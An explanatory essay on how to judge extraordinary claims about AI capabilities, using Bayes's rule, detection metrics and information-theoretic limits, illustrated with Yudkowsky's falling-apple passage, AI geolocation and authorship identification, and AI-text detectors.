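# How to weigh extraordinary claims about what AI systems could know or do

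## The problem and the basic tools

A capability claim is a statement that some AI system, present or future, can do a stated task from stated inputs. Most capability claims are ordinary, such as that a program can transcribe phone calls or sort invoices. People argue about claims that a system can get an answer no person could, from an input that seems to contain far too little information.

Three examples will come up often. In *That Alien Message* (2008), an essay on how much a mind could learn from very little data, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as a hypothesis by the third frame. In 2025, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave OpenAI's model o3 a plain photo of a beach, and o3 named the right beach in Monterey, California, according to the blog post *Testing AI's GeoGuessr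 Genius*. A year later, Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had named her as the writer of 125 words she had never published.

The claims sounded about equally wild. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, has argued that the apple passage is wrong or at least misleading, while the claims about the beach and the 125 words have held up much better under further testing.

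### Two ways to be wrong

One error is to believe a claim on thin evidence. Workado advertised a detector that could tell AI-written text from human writing with 98% accuracy. According to a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, independent testing on general-purpose text found an accuracy of 53%. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had only learned to classify academic writing, so even an honest high score on academic papers would have been weak evidence that the detector worked on blog posts. The FTC's final order bars Workado from advertising the accuracy of its detectors without "competent and reliable evidence".

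A bad AI detector loses its buyer some money, but it can do far more harm to the people whose writing it checks. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) describes a nursing student whom Australian Catholic University accused of using AI on an assignment. The university took six months to clear her, and her transcript read "results withheld" while she applied for graduate jobs. The case against another student there relied on a single report from an AI detector, which had marked 84% of his essay as machine-written. Turnitin, the detector's maker, warned customers not to punish anyone on the basis of such a report alone.

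The opposite error is to reject a claim because it sounds absurd. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, recalls that people who accused the radio pioneer Lee de Forest of fraud in 1913 cited as evidence his promise to send the human voice across the Atlantic before many years had passed. More recently, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median guess was that AI would not solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, until about 2054. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former head, predicted much faster progress in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, although formal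 validation could take several years.

The harm from wrongly dismissing a claim is less visible, because people rarely complain that a precaution wasn't taken. One example is the claim that AI can identify anonymous writers. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 56% of 398 private peer reviews from their text. A reviewer who dismissed this possibility in the spring would have kept writing candid reviews that a later model could trace.

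Forecasts of AI progress are sometimes too low and sometimes accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a set of forecasts for 2025 with the results, and the median forecast was mostly close. On FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, forecasters expected a top score of 40%, and the actual top score was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skills, their forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Raising every forecast would therefore have improved some and worsened others.

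Yudkowsky thinks that over the last few centuries, people who dismissed predictions as absurd did worse than if they had said "I don't know". One commenter under the essay objected that his examples include only absurd-sounding things that happened, since nobody keeps a list of the ones that didn't. That objection seems right, and it makes the historical argument against trusting the feeling of absurdity much weaker.

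Another commenter made a point that still holds, because it rests on arithmetic. Suppose a scoffer calls ten claims "absurd", meaning that each has a 1% probability, while someone else gives each claim 10%, and one of the ten comes true. The scoffer gave that outcome a tenth of the probability the other person did. On each of the nine claims that failed, the scoffer did better, but only by 99% to 90%, a factor of 1.1, which compounds to about 2.4 over all nine. Overall, the scoffer gave the actual outcomes about a quarter of the probability the other person did, despite being right nine times in ten. A feeling of strangeness is usually too weak a reason to be nearly certain, given how much a wrong forecast at that confidence hurts the overall score.

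Nobody can entirely avoid relying on the sense that a claim is absurd. *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a blog post about a planned Saudi skyscraper as long as Ireland, argues that every chain of reasoning eventually rests on a judgment that something is too silly to believe. If so, the practical approach is to give a strange claim a lower probability and then raise it if evidence supports the claim.

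Philosophers have argued over which of the two errors to fear more. The Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford held that believing anything on insufficient evidence is always wrong, a position that Pepperdine University's *The Will to Believe* sets beside William James's reply. James (1896), in *The Will to Believe*, compared Clifford to a general who tells soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound. But James thought that waiting for evidence is nearly always wise in scientific questions, because nobody has to decide today. When a choice is forced, waiting is also a risk. (James wanted to defend religious faith this way, though that requires much more argument.) Some claims about AI capabilities can wait for evidence, such as whether a superintelligence could work out relativity from an apple. But someone deciding tonight whether to post a frank anonymous review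 of a former employer has to judge how likely it is that an AI could identify them.

### Odds and Bayes's rule

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or from 0% to 100%. Odds express the same information as the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false, so a probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Odds of *a* to *b* correspond to a probability of *a*/(*a* + *b*).

The **prior** is the probability someone gives a claim before considering the evidence in question. It often comes from a **base rate**, which is how often something is true in a relevant group of cases. If 3 of 60 comparable past announcements held up, the base rate is 5%, which is a reasonable prior for the next one.

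The **likelihood ratio** measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, since it would turn up equally often either way. Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, joins the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

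The posterior odds are the odds after the evidence. If a claim has a prior of 1%, its prior odds are 1 to 99. A demonstration with a likelihood ratio of 20 raises those odds to 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

Many people find that answer too low, but counting cases helps explain it. Imagine 10,000 claims of this sort, of which 100 are true and 9,900 are false. Suppose 80% of the true claims come with an impressive demonstration, as do 4% of the false ones, which gives the ratio of 20. False claims are so much more common that they still account for 396 of the 476 demonstrations, while true claims account for 80. The chance that a claim with an impressive demonstration is true is therefore 80 out of 476, which is again 17%.

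A claim with a low prior therefore needs evidence with a high likelihood ratio to become probable. If the prior odds are 1 to 99, the ratio must be 99 to bring the claim to an even chance and 891 to bring it to 90%. If the prior is one in a million, a ratio of 20 raises it only to one in 50,000. The claim is still 20 times as likely as before, and one in 50,000 becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

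A high ratio comes mostly from a small denominator, the share of false claims that come with a demonstration. If every true claim in the example came with a demonstration, instead of 80% of them, the ratio would rise only from 20 to 25 and the posterior to 20%. If the share of false claims with a demonstration fell from 4% to 0.4%, the ratio would be 200 and the posterior 67%. So it is useful to ask how often a striking result would turn up without the ability, through luck, a leaked answer or a selective report. If that happens for one false claim in 50, the ratio cannot exceed 50, however impressive the demonstration looks.

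AI-text detectors show how much real ratios can differ. Suppose one essay in ten in a class is AI-written, and a detector flags an essay.

- A detector that is right 98% of the time on both kinds of text, as Workado's advertising might lead a teacher to assume, has a ratio of 98 to 2, or 49. The flagged essay is then 84% likely to be AI-written.
- At 53%, with the errors spread evenly, the ratio is 53 to 47, about 1.1, and the probability creeps from 10% to 11%.
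- Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. That is a ratio of roughly 9,400, and a probability of 99.9%.

The last figure is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that a specialised detector had labelled human. If all of those flags were mistakes, and Carbon still caught 97% of AI texts, the ratio would drop to about 190 and the probability to 96%. That is still strong evidence, but hardly enough on its own to expel a student.

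In May 2026 many people mocked the literary magazine Granta for asking Claude whether AI had written one of its published stories. Desai and colleagues conclude that Granta was "just a few months early". A claim about what AI can do needs a date and the name of a system, or people will keep repeating it after it stops being true.

Independent pieces of evidence can be combined by multiplying their ratios. Two independent demonstrations with a ratio of 20 each give a combined ratio of 400, which raises the probability of the 1% claim to 80%. Ten screenshots from one user's account are much weaker evidence than ten independent demonstrations, because if the account had leaked the answer, it would have leaked it all ten times.

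### Precision, recall and AUC

Studies usually report rates over many cases, and the choice of rate can make the same system look excellent or useless. In the invented example below, a detector reads 1,000 texts, 100 of which are AI-written.

| | Flagged as AI | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

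**Recall** is the share of the true cases that the system finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. **Precision** is the share of its positive answers that are right, here 80 of 125, or 64%. **Accuracy**, the share of all answers that are right, is 93.5%, which is less impressive than it sounds because a detector that never flagged anything would score 90%.

**AUC** (short for "area under the curve") is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random AI-written text and one random human text, the detector here flags only the AI-written one with probability 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. It gives both the same result with probability 0.23, and a coin toss would rank half of those pairs correctly. The AUC is therefore 0.76 + 0.115, or about 0.88. Most real systems give graded scores instead of a yes or no, so they have fewer ties.

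If only 100 of 10,000 texts are AI-written, the same detector still finds 80 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 9,900 human texts, or 495. Its precision falls from 64% to 14%. Recall and AUC stay the same because, unlike precision, they don't depend on how common AI-written texts are. Bayes's rule gives the same precision figures. The detector's likelihood ratio is 80% over 5%, or 16, so prior odds of 1 to 9 become 16 to 9 (64%), and prior odds of 1 to 99 become 16 to 99 (14%). A detector with a high AUC in a study with equal numbers of positive and negative cases can therefore produce mostly false alarms in use.

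Precision and recall also trade off against each other, since a system that answers only when it is confident will be right more often but find less, so careful studies report both. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) used large language models to match pseudonymous accounts to the people behind them. They reached up to 68% recall at 90% precision, while the best older method had close to 0% recall at that precision. In the best case, then, the system found about two-thirds of the true matches, and one in ten of the matches it named was wrong. That is accurate enough for a stalker with time to check each name, but an employer who fired people based on these matches would fire the wrong person one time in ten.

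### The order of the steps

The steps are ordered from quickest to slowest. Reading a claim closely takes a few minutes and settles a surprising number of disputes, while a good controlled test can take months.

1. State exactly what the system is said to do, and from what inputs.
2. Check whether the data contain the answer.
3. Check whether anyone or anything could predict or compute the answer from them.
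4. Set a starting probability.
5. Weigh the evidence, from anecdotes to controlled tests.
6. Rule out shortcuts and leaked answers.
7. Find out for whom the ability works, and how often.
8. Judge what later systems could do.
9. Decide how to act while the claim is unsettled.

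## Stating exactly what the system is said to do

"AI can tell where a photo was taken" might mean that one model once identified one beach, or that any stranger with a phone can locate any holiday photo within a minute. Someone could reasonably believe the first claim and doubt the second, and two people arguing over the sentence may not notice that they have different claims in mind.

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. The connection is often weak. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel et al., 2025), the paper behind the guide, gives the example of people who claim that a model has general reasoning ability because it did well on graduate-level exam questions.

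### A form with six blanks

A vague claim becomes checkable once someone fills in six blanks:

1. **System.** Which model and version, with what settings? Nobody can test "AI".
2. **Input.** What does the system receive? A photo file may carry its coordinates in the metadata, while a screenshot of the same photo does not.
3. **Prior knowledge and tools.** What did the system learn beforehand, what can it look up, and what hints does the user give it?
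4. **Output and tolerance.** What counts as a right answer? It could be the country, a point within 25 kilometres, or the exact beach, and the system could have one guess or ten.
5. **Success rate.** How often is it right, and over which cases?
6. **Cost and date.** How much money, time and human help does it take, and by when will it work?

With invented figures, the claim about photos might become: "By June 2027, a named model without web search will be given 1,000 outdoor photos taken at random places in Europe, one at a time and stripped of metadata. For at least half of them, it will name a point within 25 kilometres of the camera, at a cost of under a dollar per photo." People who disagree about this claim can test it. Changing 25 kilometres to 25 metres would make it a different claim, which would need its own evidence.

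Scientific claims cause a lot of confusion about what the system produced, because "AI made a discovery in physics" can describe very different achievements. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) sorts discoveries into new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. It gives examples of AI discoveries for the first two kinds and a question mark for the third, where it places general relativity.

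Predicting well is also different from finding the underlying law. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), an article in a Chinese science newspaper, reports that the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model of orbital mechanics several simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but it produced a different law of gravity for each system, and every one was wrong.

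Dismissive claims need the form too, such as the popular claim that AI still fails at things any person finds easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote questions that some earlier model had got wrong, and kept a group of questions only if at least three of four people had solved its original question. Even so, individual people using at most pen and paper answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, while the five best models got 96% to 98% of all the questions right on a single try. If "fails" means doing worse than one ordinary person on one attempt, the claim is probably false of the best models on this test. If it means sometimes getting a very easy question wrong, the claim is true of the models and also of people.

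### The levels from possibility to use

Even a complete form leaves out how firmly someone asserts the claim, since "it could be done" and "people do it every day" can describe the same task.

| Level | What establishes it | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Not contradictory | A description of the task that contains no contradiction | That physics allows it |
| Allowed by physics | A calculation that the information, energy and time needed are within known limits | That anyone could get the data or build the machine |
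| Feasible with obtainable data and computing | An estimate that names the data, the method and the amount of computing | That anyone will do it |
| Shown once | One test that a system without the ability would probably have failed | That it would work again, or on other inputs |
| Shown reliably | Many runs on varied inputs, with every failure counted | That it works on other kinds of cases, or at a bearable price |
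| Cheap and in use | Prices and records of use | That it works well |

A task that passes the first two levels is possible in principle. Only a few claims fail at the first level. For example, no detector can always tell from wording alone whether a person or a machine wrote a text, because both can write the same sentence. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of learning that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity, passes the first level because it is free of contradiction. It fails at the second because it would need infinite computing power, which no physical machine has.

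Success at a higher level usually implies success at the lower ones. For example, if a system has really done something once, nobody needs a calculation to show that physics allows it. The last level is an exception because people can buy and use a product that doesn't work, as the FTC's complaint about Workado's detector suggests.

A system can do something once and still be far from doing it reliably. Kelly and colleagues grouped each original question in their test with three close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. The five best models averaged 85.8%. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time (0.97 to the 16th power). The higher real figure means the errors cluster: the models are dependable on most groups and fail repeatedly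 on a few. Clustered errors are better for users than random ones, since users can learn which tasks to avoid. About 73% of the wrong answers came from questions about seeing, such as counting objects or naming colours.

The same answers therefore support a headline of 97% or 86%, depending on what "can do it" means. Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *Position* that a test score never directly measures capability, because reading it that way already assumes some theory of what capability involves. That seems right, and writing the required success rate into the claim before the test is an easy way to make the theory explicit.

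Reliability can also lag far behind capability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) tests 15 models on two benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Over 24 months, capability rose rapidly but reliability improved only a little. Even the more accurate models gave inconsistent results from run to run and did worse when the researchers reworded a request.

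Cost should be a separate level because making a task cheaper can have large effects even when the task was already possible. For example, language models can identify the people behind pseudonymous accounts that a patient investigator could already have traced.

### Sliding up and sliding down

People move up the levels when they start from "nothing rules it out" and conclude "it will happen". Four steps separate a capability that physics allows from one that is cheap and in use. If each step had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the chance of completing all four would be 41%. At 50% each, it would be 6%.

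This arithmetic can also make an outcome look too unlikely. A striking result from one laboratory attracts money and competitors, so the later steps may be much more likely than they look from the start. A sceptic who splits the path into a dozen small steps and gives each too low a probability can make almost anything look hopeless.

*That Alien Message* argues that the theoretical limit on what a mind could learn from its senses is far above anything humans achieve. To describe that limit, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine infinite computing power and a simulation of every possible universe with simple physics. A limit that high is little evidence of how close a real machine could get, but readers can easily come away thinking that one could reach it. Yudkowsky himself would bet, though not at very extreme odds, that nobody will ever come close to using sensory data efficiently.

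People can understate what a system could do by going from "nobody has shown it" to "it is impossible". Radiologists made roughly this mistake when they assumed that an X-ray could not reveal a patient's race. Yudkowsky describes a related mistake, in which people hear that there is a limit on what a mind can infer and assume the limit is low. He points out that a supernova's power output is also limited, but a flame-retardant suit won't protect anyone from it.

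*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). A failed test is strong evidence against competence only if a competent system would probably have passed. The least reliable model that Kelly and colleagues tested would get all 16 answers right in fewer than a fifth of the groups, but at least one right in over 98% of them. Concluding from one failure that the model couldn't do the task would often have been wrong. Still, at least one success in 16 tries is weak evidence of ability, because guessing among four possible answers would achieve it 99% of the time.

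Some claims that an AI system can't do something rest on more than a record of failures. Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *LLMs can't jump* that large language models are "structurally incapable" of the creative step behind general relativity. Einstein could not have deduced the theory's axioms, since deductions start from axioms, and he had too little data to generalise from. Zahavy concludes that Einstein must have used abduction, the invention of a new explanation, and that language models have no mechanism for it.

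This is the right kind of argument for such a strong conclusion, but its last step is much weaker than the rest, because showing that Einstein needed abduction doesn't show that a model trained on text can't learn it. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced small new abstractions, although it also combined ideas already in the literature. That isn't a new theory of physics, but it makes "structurally incapable" harder to defend. It also matters which systems the claim covers. Zahavy's claim is only about language models, and he suggests that AI systems with physically consistent models of the world might be capable of abduction.

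### Yudkowsky's falling apple

Yudkowsky claimed that a "Bayesian superintelligence", one that updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule, "would invent General Relativity as a hypothesis" by the third frame of the falling apple. He added that General Relativity would perhaps not be the dominant hypothesis compared with Newton's mechanics, but would still be "under direct consideration".

| Blank | What Yudkowsky gives | What is still open |
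|---|---|---|
| System | A Bayesian superintelligence | Whether it is a mathematical ideal or a machine someone could build |
| Input | Three frames of a falling apple, or perhaps one that shows a bent blade of grass | The resolution, the frame rate and the background |
| Prior knowledge and tools | Nothing explicit | Whether it knows any physics, or what a camera is |
| Output and tolerance | General relativity as a hypothesis, perhaps ranked below Newton's theory | How many other hypotheses may be on the list |
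| Success rate | "Would" for three frames, "might" for one | Any figure |
| Cost and date | Nothing for the superintelligence | The computing time and the year |

The passage has two readings, depending on how the output blank is filled in. On the weak reading, the system thinks of general relativity as one possible law among many. On the strong reading, the frames also give it reason to favour the theory over rivals.

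We can tell the two readings apart by imagining the webcam switched off. A superintelligence that explored geometry for its own sake might still write down Einstein's equations, much as Bernhard Riemann worked out the geometry decades before Einstein needed it. The weak reading could therefore be true even if the apple contributed nothing. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could produce Newton's equations without having deduced them. The strong reading requires the frames to be more probable if general relativity is true than if its rivals are (a likelihood ratio above 1), and titotal's calculations address this reading.

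titotal takes the passage to mean that a superintelligence with no other information would give Newtonian gravity a high probability after three frames, and general relativity a "decently high likelihood" after one frame of an apple and one of grass. That is somewhat stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, since he said only that the system "might" guess the theory from one frame. But "under direct consideration" does suggest more than an entry on an endless list. A checkable version would need a number, for example that general relativity is among the system's hundred most probable laws of gravity after the third frame and was not before the first.

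Yudkowsky also changes the system from one paragraph to the next. Right after his claim about the superintelligence, he writes that "we would think of it", where "we" is human civilisation with ten years to study each frame. A summary from the LessWrong wiki, reprinted in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, has a still milder version, in which a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce "principles on the order of Galilean gravity" from one or two frames. Galilean gravity is the rule that things fall with constant acceleration, which is far less to deduce than Einstein's theory of curved spacetime. Someone could consistently accept the milder claim and reject the original.

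The claim depends most on what the system already knows. At one extreme, the system starts with nothing and must work out that the numbers it receives form a picture, that the picture shows objects in space, and that the objects obey laws. Yudkowsky seems to have had in mind a system that starts with plenty of mathematics, since he argues that even minds from a universe with different physics would have invented calculus and vector spaces. The humans in his story also have centuries of their own science.

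A system could also start with the physics of Einstein's day. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on knowledge from before 1911 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists what Einstein started from: the constant speed of light, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, the equivalence principle (that free fall feels locally like having no gravity), and an unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A system that knows all this has little need for a video of an apple. If it succeeded, it would show that it can build theories, which is a different ability from inferring physics from three frames of video.

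The cutoff year matters too. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the equivalence principle, so a model with Hassabis's cutoff would start with two of his big ideas. The independent researcher Michael Hla set a harder task with a model trained only on text from before 1900, though he gave it some help, including Einstein's later thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model mostly failed, but it once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon.

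At the far extreme, the system starts with today's physics, and the claim becomes trivial because any current chatbot can recite general relativity. A system can still recognise a theory after the names are removed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a fairly small language model two rival theories from an episode in the history of science and asked it to pick the one that reinterpreted the facts in a new way. With every variable renamed and the supporting statistics withheld, the model did no better than guessing on dark energy and quasicrystals. On relativity it was still right 12 times out of 12, because the expression (1 − *v*²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever letter replaces *v*.

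Training a model only on old texts is a better safeguard, but later information can still get in. Nick Levine and colleagues built a model meant to know nothing after 1930, yet it sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly because archives contain wrong dates and digitisation errors.

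## Checking whether the data contain the answer

If we know what data an AI system would use, we can sometimes reject a claim about what it could work out without running a test, because the data may not contain the answer. For example, if two different answers would have produced exactly the same photo, no system can tell from the photo alone which one is right, however intelligent it is. More often, a photo fits some answers better than others. Information theory measures, in bits, how far the photo narrows them down.

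### Counting bits

One bit is the information that halves the number of equally likely answers. Picking one answer out of *M* equally likely ones therefore takes log₂ *M* bits, the number of halvings needed to get from *M* to 1.

| Question | Equally likely answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,024 options? | 1,024 | 10 |
| Where in Europe, to within 25 kilometres? | about 5,000 | 12 |
| Where in Europe, to within 25 metres? | about 5 billion | 32 |
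| Which living person? | about 8 billion | 33 |

Ordinary facts supply these bits quickly. Learning that someone lives in a particular city of 8 million people supplies 10 bits, because only one person in a thousand lives there. A birthday without the year adds another 8.5 bits, which leaves about 22,000 candidates. Bits from different clues add up only if the clues are independent. You learn little from hearing that someone speaks Danish if you already know that they live in Copenhagen.

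Kelsey Piper's 125 words had to supply only about a quarter of a bit each to single her out from everyone alive. A model that assumes the writer is a journalist who publishes in English needs even less information per word. The bit count is therefore no reason to dismiss that claim, strange as it sounded. But the model must also have learned how Piper writes, so models can't name authors with no public writing.

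### Why processing cannot add information

Suppose *X* is the hidden fact, *Y* is the data, and *Z* is whatever a system works out from the data. The mutual information I(*X*; *Y*) is the average number of bits that the data supply about the fact. The data processing inequality states that

I(*X*; *Z*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y*)

The system's output *Z* can't contain more information about the fact *X* than the data *Y* did. Someone who already has *Y* could run the same program and get *Z*, so they learn nothing new about *X* from *Z*. Random choices in the program don't help, since those choices have nothing to do with *X*.

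Software that sharpens a blurred licence plate may draw a crisp 8 even when the blur fits an 8 and a B equally well. The crispness comes from what the software learned about licence plates in general, and the character is a guess.

The inequality holds only if *Y* is the system's only source of information about the fact. Prior knowledge, a web search and coordinates in the photo's metadata are all additional sources. If *K* stands for everything the system already knows, the inequality becomes I(*X*; *Z* | *K*) ≤ I(*X*; *Y* | *K*), where the bar means "given". A system that has seen a million labelled beaches may be able to identify a beach from a photo in which a newcomer would find almost no clues.

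What people can read from data is a poor guide to what the data contain. X-rays can reveal a patient's race, for example, though radiologists had thought they couldn't. Data can also contain an answer that nobody can extract. The product of two huge primes determines both primes, but finding them may take far too long.

### From missing bits to a minimum error rate

Fano's inequality turns missing information into a minimum error rate. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, describe it as the oldest tool for proving that no algorithm can do a task, and arguably still the most versatile and widespread. Let H(*X*|*Y*) be the number of bits still unknown after seeing the data, and *P* the chance that the system's answer is wrong. Then

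H(*X*|*Y*) ≤ h(*P*) + *P* × log₂(*M* − 1)

where h(*P*) = −*P* log₂ *P* − (1 − *P*) log₂(1 − *P*).

The right-hand side is the cost of correcting the system's answer. Someone first has to learn whether it is wrong, which takes h(*P*) bits and never more than one. If it is wrong, they also have to learn which of the other *M* − 1 answers is right. The information still missing can't exceed that total. Rounding h(*P*) up to 1 and *M* − 1 up to *M* gives a simpler version:

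*P* ≥ (H(*X*|*Y*) − 1) / log₂ *M*

If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers and the data carry 4 bits about which is right, 6 of the original 10 bits remain unknown. By Fano's inequality, the error rate is then at least (6 − 1)/10, or 50%. No future model can get below that rate without more data or more prior knowledge.

The actual error rate can be much higher than the minimum, depending on how the 4 bits are spread:

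- If the data always cut the list to 64 equally likely answers, the best guess is wrong 98% of the time.
- If the data reveal the answer outright in 40% of cases and nothing in the others, the error rate is about 60%.
- If the data pick out one answer that is right half the time and give no hint about the others, the error rate is 50%, the minimum.

The second case matters most for privacy. 40% of the people are completely exposed, and the system can identify which ones, even though the data carry a safe-sounding average of only 4 of the 10 bits.

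Fano's inequality can show that a claim is impossible but not that it is feasible. If the data supplied 9 of the 10 bits, the simpler version would give a minimum error rate of zero, which rules out nothing. The basic inequality also counts a near miss as an error, which is too strict for a claim about locating photos. *Distance-based and continuum Fano inequalities with applications to statistical estimation* (2013) extends it to guesses that only need to be within some distance of the truth.

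### titotal's case against the apple

Nobody can calculate how many bits three video frames carry about the laws of physics. In practice, we can instead check whether different laws would have produced the same frames, as titotal does for Yudkowsky's example of a falling apple.

titotal starts by granting the superintelligence a good deal. Suppose it works out that the numbers it receives form a picture. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its middle move further than those near its edge, and some disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other. That is enough to suggest a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame can show that the apple is speeding up. It can't show that the acceleration is constant, though, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly.

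Even with more frames, many explanations of the fall would remain. The camera could be in an accelerating spaceship. The ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or act on some unseen property similar to electric charge. Objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, so Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations, counts against it.

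A system that did think of attracting masses would still need to find out how the pull changes with distance. In the time an apple takes to fall one metre, it would fall about 50 nanometres further under Newton's inverse-square law than under a constant pull. If each webcam pixel covers a millimetre, the difference is a twenty-thousandth of a pixel. Einstein's corrections to Newton are smaller still, roughly one part in a billion near the Earth's surface.

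More footage would help less than it seems, because each frame mostly repeats the last. Even if every frame gave an equally good, independent measurement of the acceleration, going from 20 frames to 2,000 would add only 3.3 bits about its value. Sharper pictures don't necessarily help either. titotal points out that in a pitch-black room with the lens cap on, a 400-megapixel camera records little more than a Game Boy camera does.

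The system also can't isolate the force it needs to measure. titotal imagines two apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, and calculates how strongly they attract each other. The post makes an arithmetic slip here, so the sum is worth redoing:

- The force is 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5², or about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.
- Dividing by the mass of 0.1 kg gives an acceleration of 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post has 2 × 10⁻¹², about a tenth of that.
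- In ten seconds each apple moves about 1.3 nanometres, where the post has 0.1.
- With nothing else acting on them, the apples would collide after about 1.2 days, where the post has five.

A movement of 1.3 nanometres is still hundreds of thousands of times too small for a webcam to detect. By the post's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, about seven billion times the gravitational attraction between two apples. Averaging over many videos would cancel out the effect of random gusts. But two apples side by side also change the airflow around them, perhaps in a way that pushes them together every time, and averaging can't remove an error that is always in the same direction. Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance, with a 160 kg ball and a case to keep out draughts, to measure the attraction between objects in a laboratory.

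titotal also gives an outdated figure for Mercury, writing that its orbit drifts 38 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The modern value is about 43, and 38 was Urbain Le Verrier's estimate when he discovered the discrepancy in 1859. General relativity predicts that each time a planet goes around the Sun, its orbit turns by an extra 6π*GM*/(*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians, where *M* is the Sun's mass, *a* is half the long axis of the orbit, and *e* measures how stretched the orbit is. For Mercury that comes to 5.02 × 10⁻⁷ radians, or 43 arcseconds over the 415 orbits it completes in a century. Neither correction affects the argument, because an apple in front of a webcam reveals nothing about Mercury's orbit.

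The blade of grass is no easier to use, because its shape depends on its density, its mass and whatever holds it upright, and the picture doesn't show any of these separately.

titotal also played a trick on the reader. The post shows an apple and some grass and invites people to work out how a superintelligence might deduce relativity from them, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The software behind them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. A system that sees only the pictures would have to take seriously any physics that someone could program, including none at all, as in a hand-drawn cartoon.

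### The replies

Defenders of the apple passage have several replies, and some of them are strong.

The laws of physics seem to be short. By one rough guess, a program could state general relativity in under a kilobyte. Solomonoff induction gives a program of *L* bits a prior of about 2 to the power −*L*, so a short law starts with a reasonable prior and needs relatively little evidence. A picture of an apple can hold megabytes, but most of that data describes the apple's skin and the camera's noise, so the picture may still contain too little evidence to identify the law.

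The program also has to predict the pixels, so it must describe a camera, a planet and an apple as well as the laws. That description is probably far longer than the laws. Once the program includes it, "things fall with constant acceleration" predicts the frames as well as general relativity does and takes fewer bits to write. Each extra bit halves the prior probability, so a law that needs 100 more bits has a prior 2¹⁰⁰ times lower.

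A related reply concerns the prior. It says that general relativity may be no more complicated than Newton's theory, since Einstein's equations fit on one line in the mathematics of curved spaces. Newton's theory may look much simpler to people because they learn flat space first, and a mind that had spent ages exploring geometry might see it differently. This is a fair reason not to treat Newton as the automatic default. But both theories predict the same pixels, so the likelihood ratio between them is almost exactly 1, and the frames barely change their relative odds.

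The spaceship explanation supports Yudkowsky a little, because it is close to the equivalence principle that Einstein started from. Someone who saw several different objects fall at the same rate would have one of Einstein's main clues, but only if they also knew that the objects differ in mass, which a webcam doesn't show.

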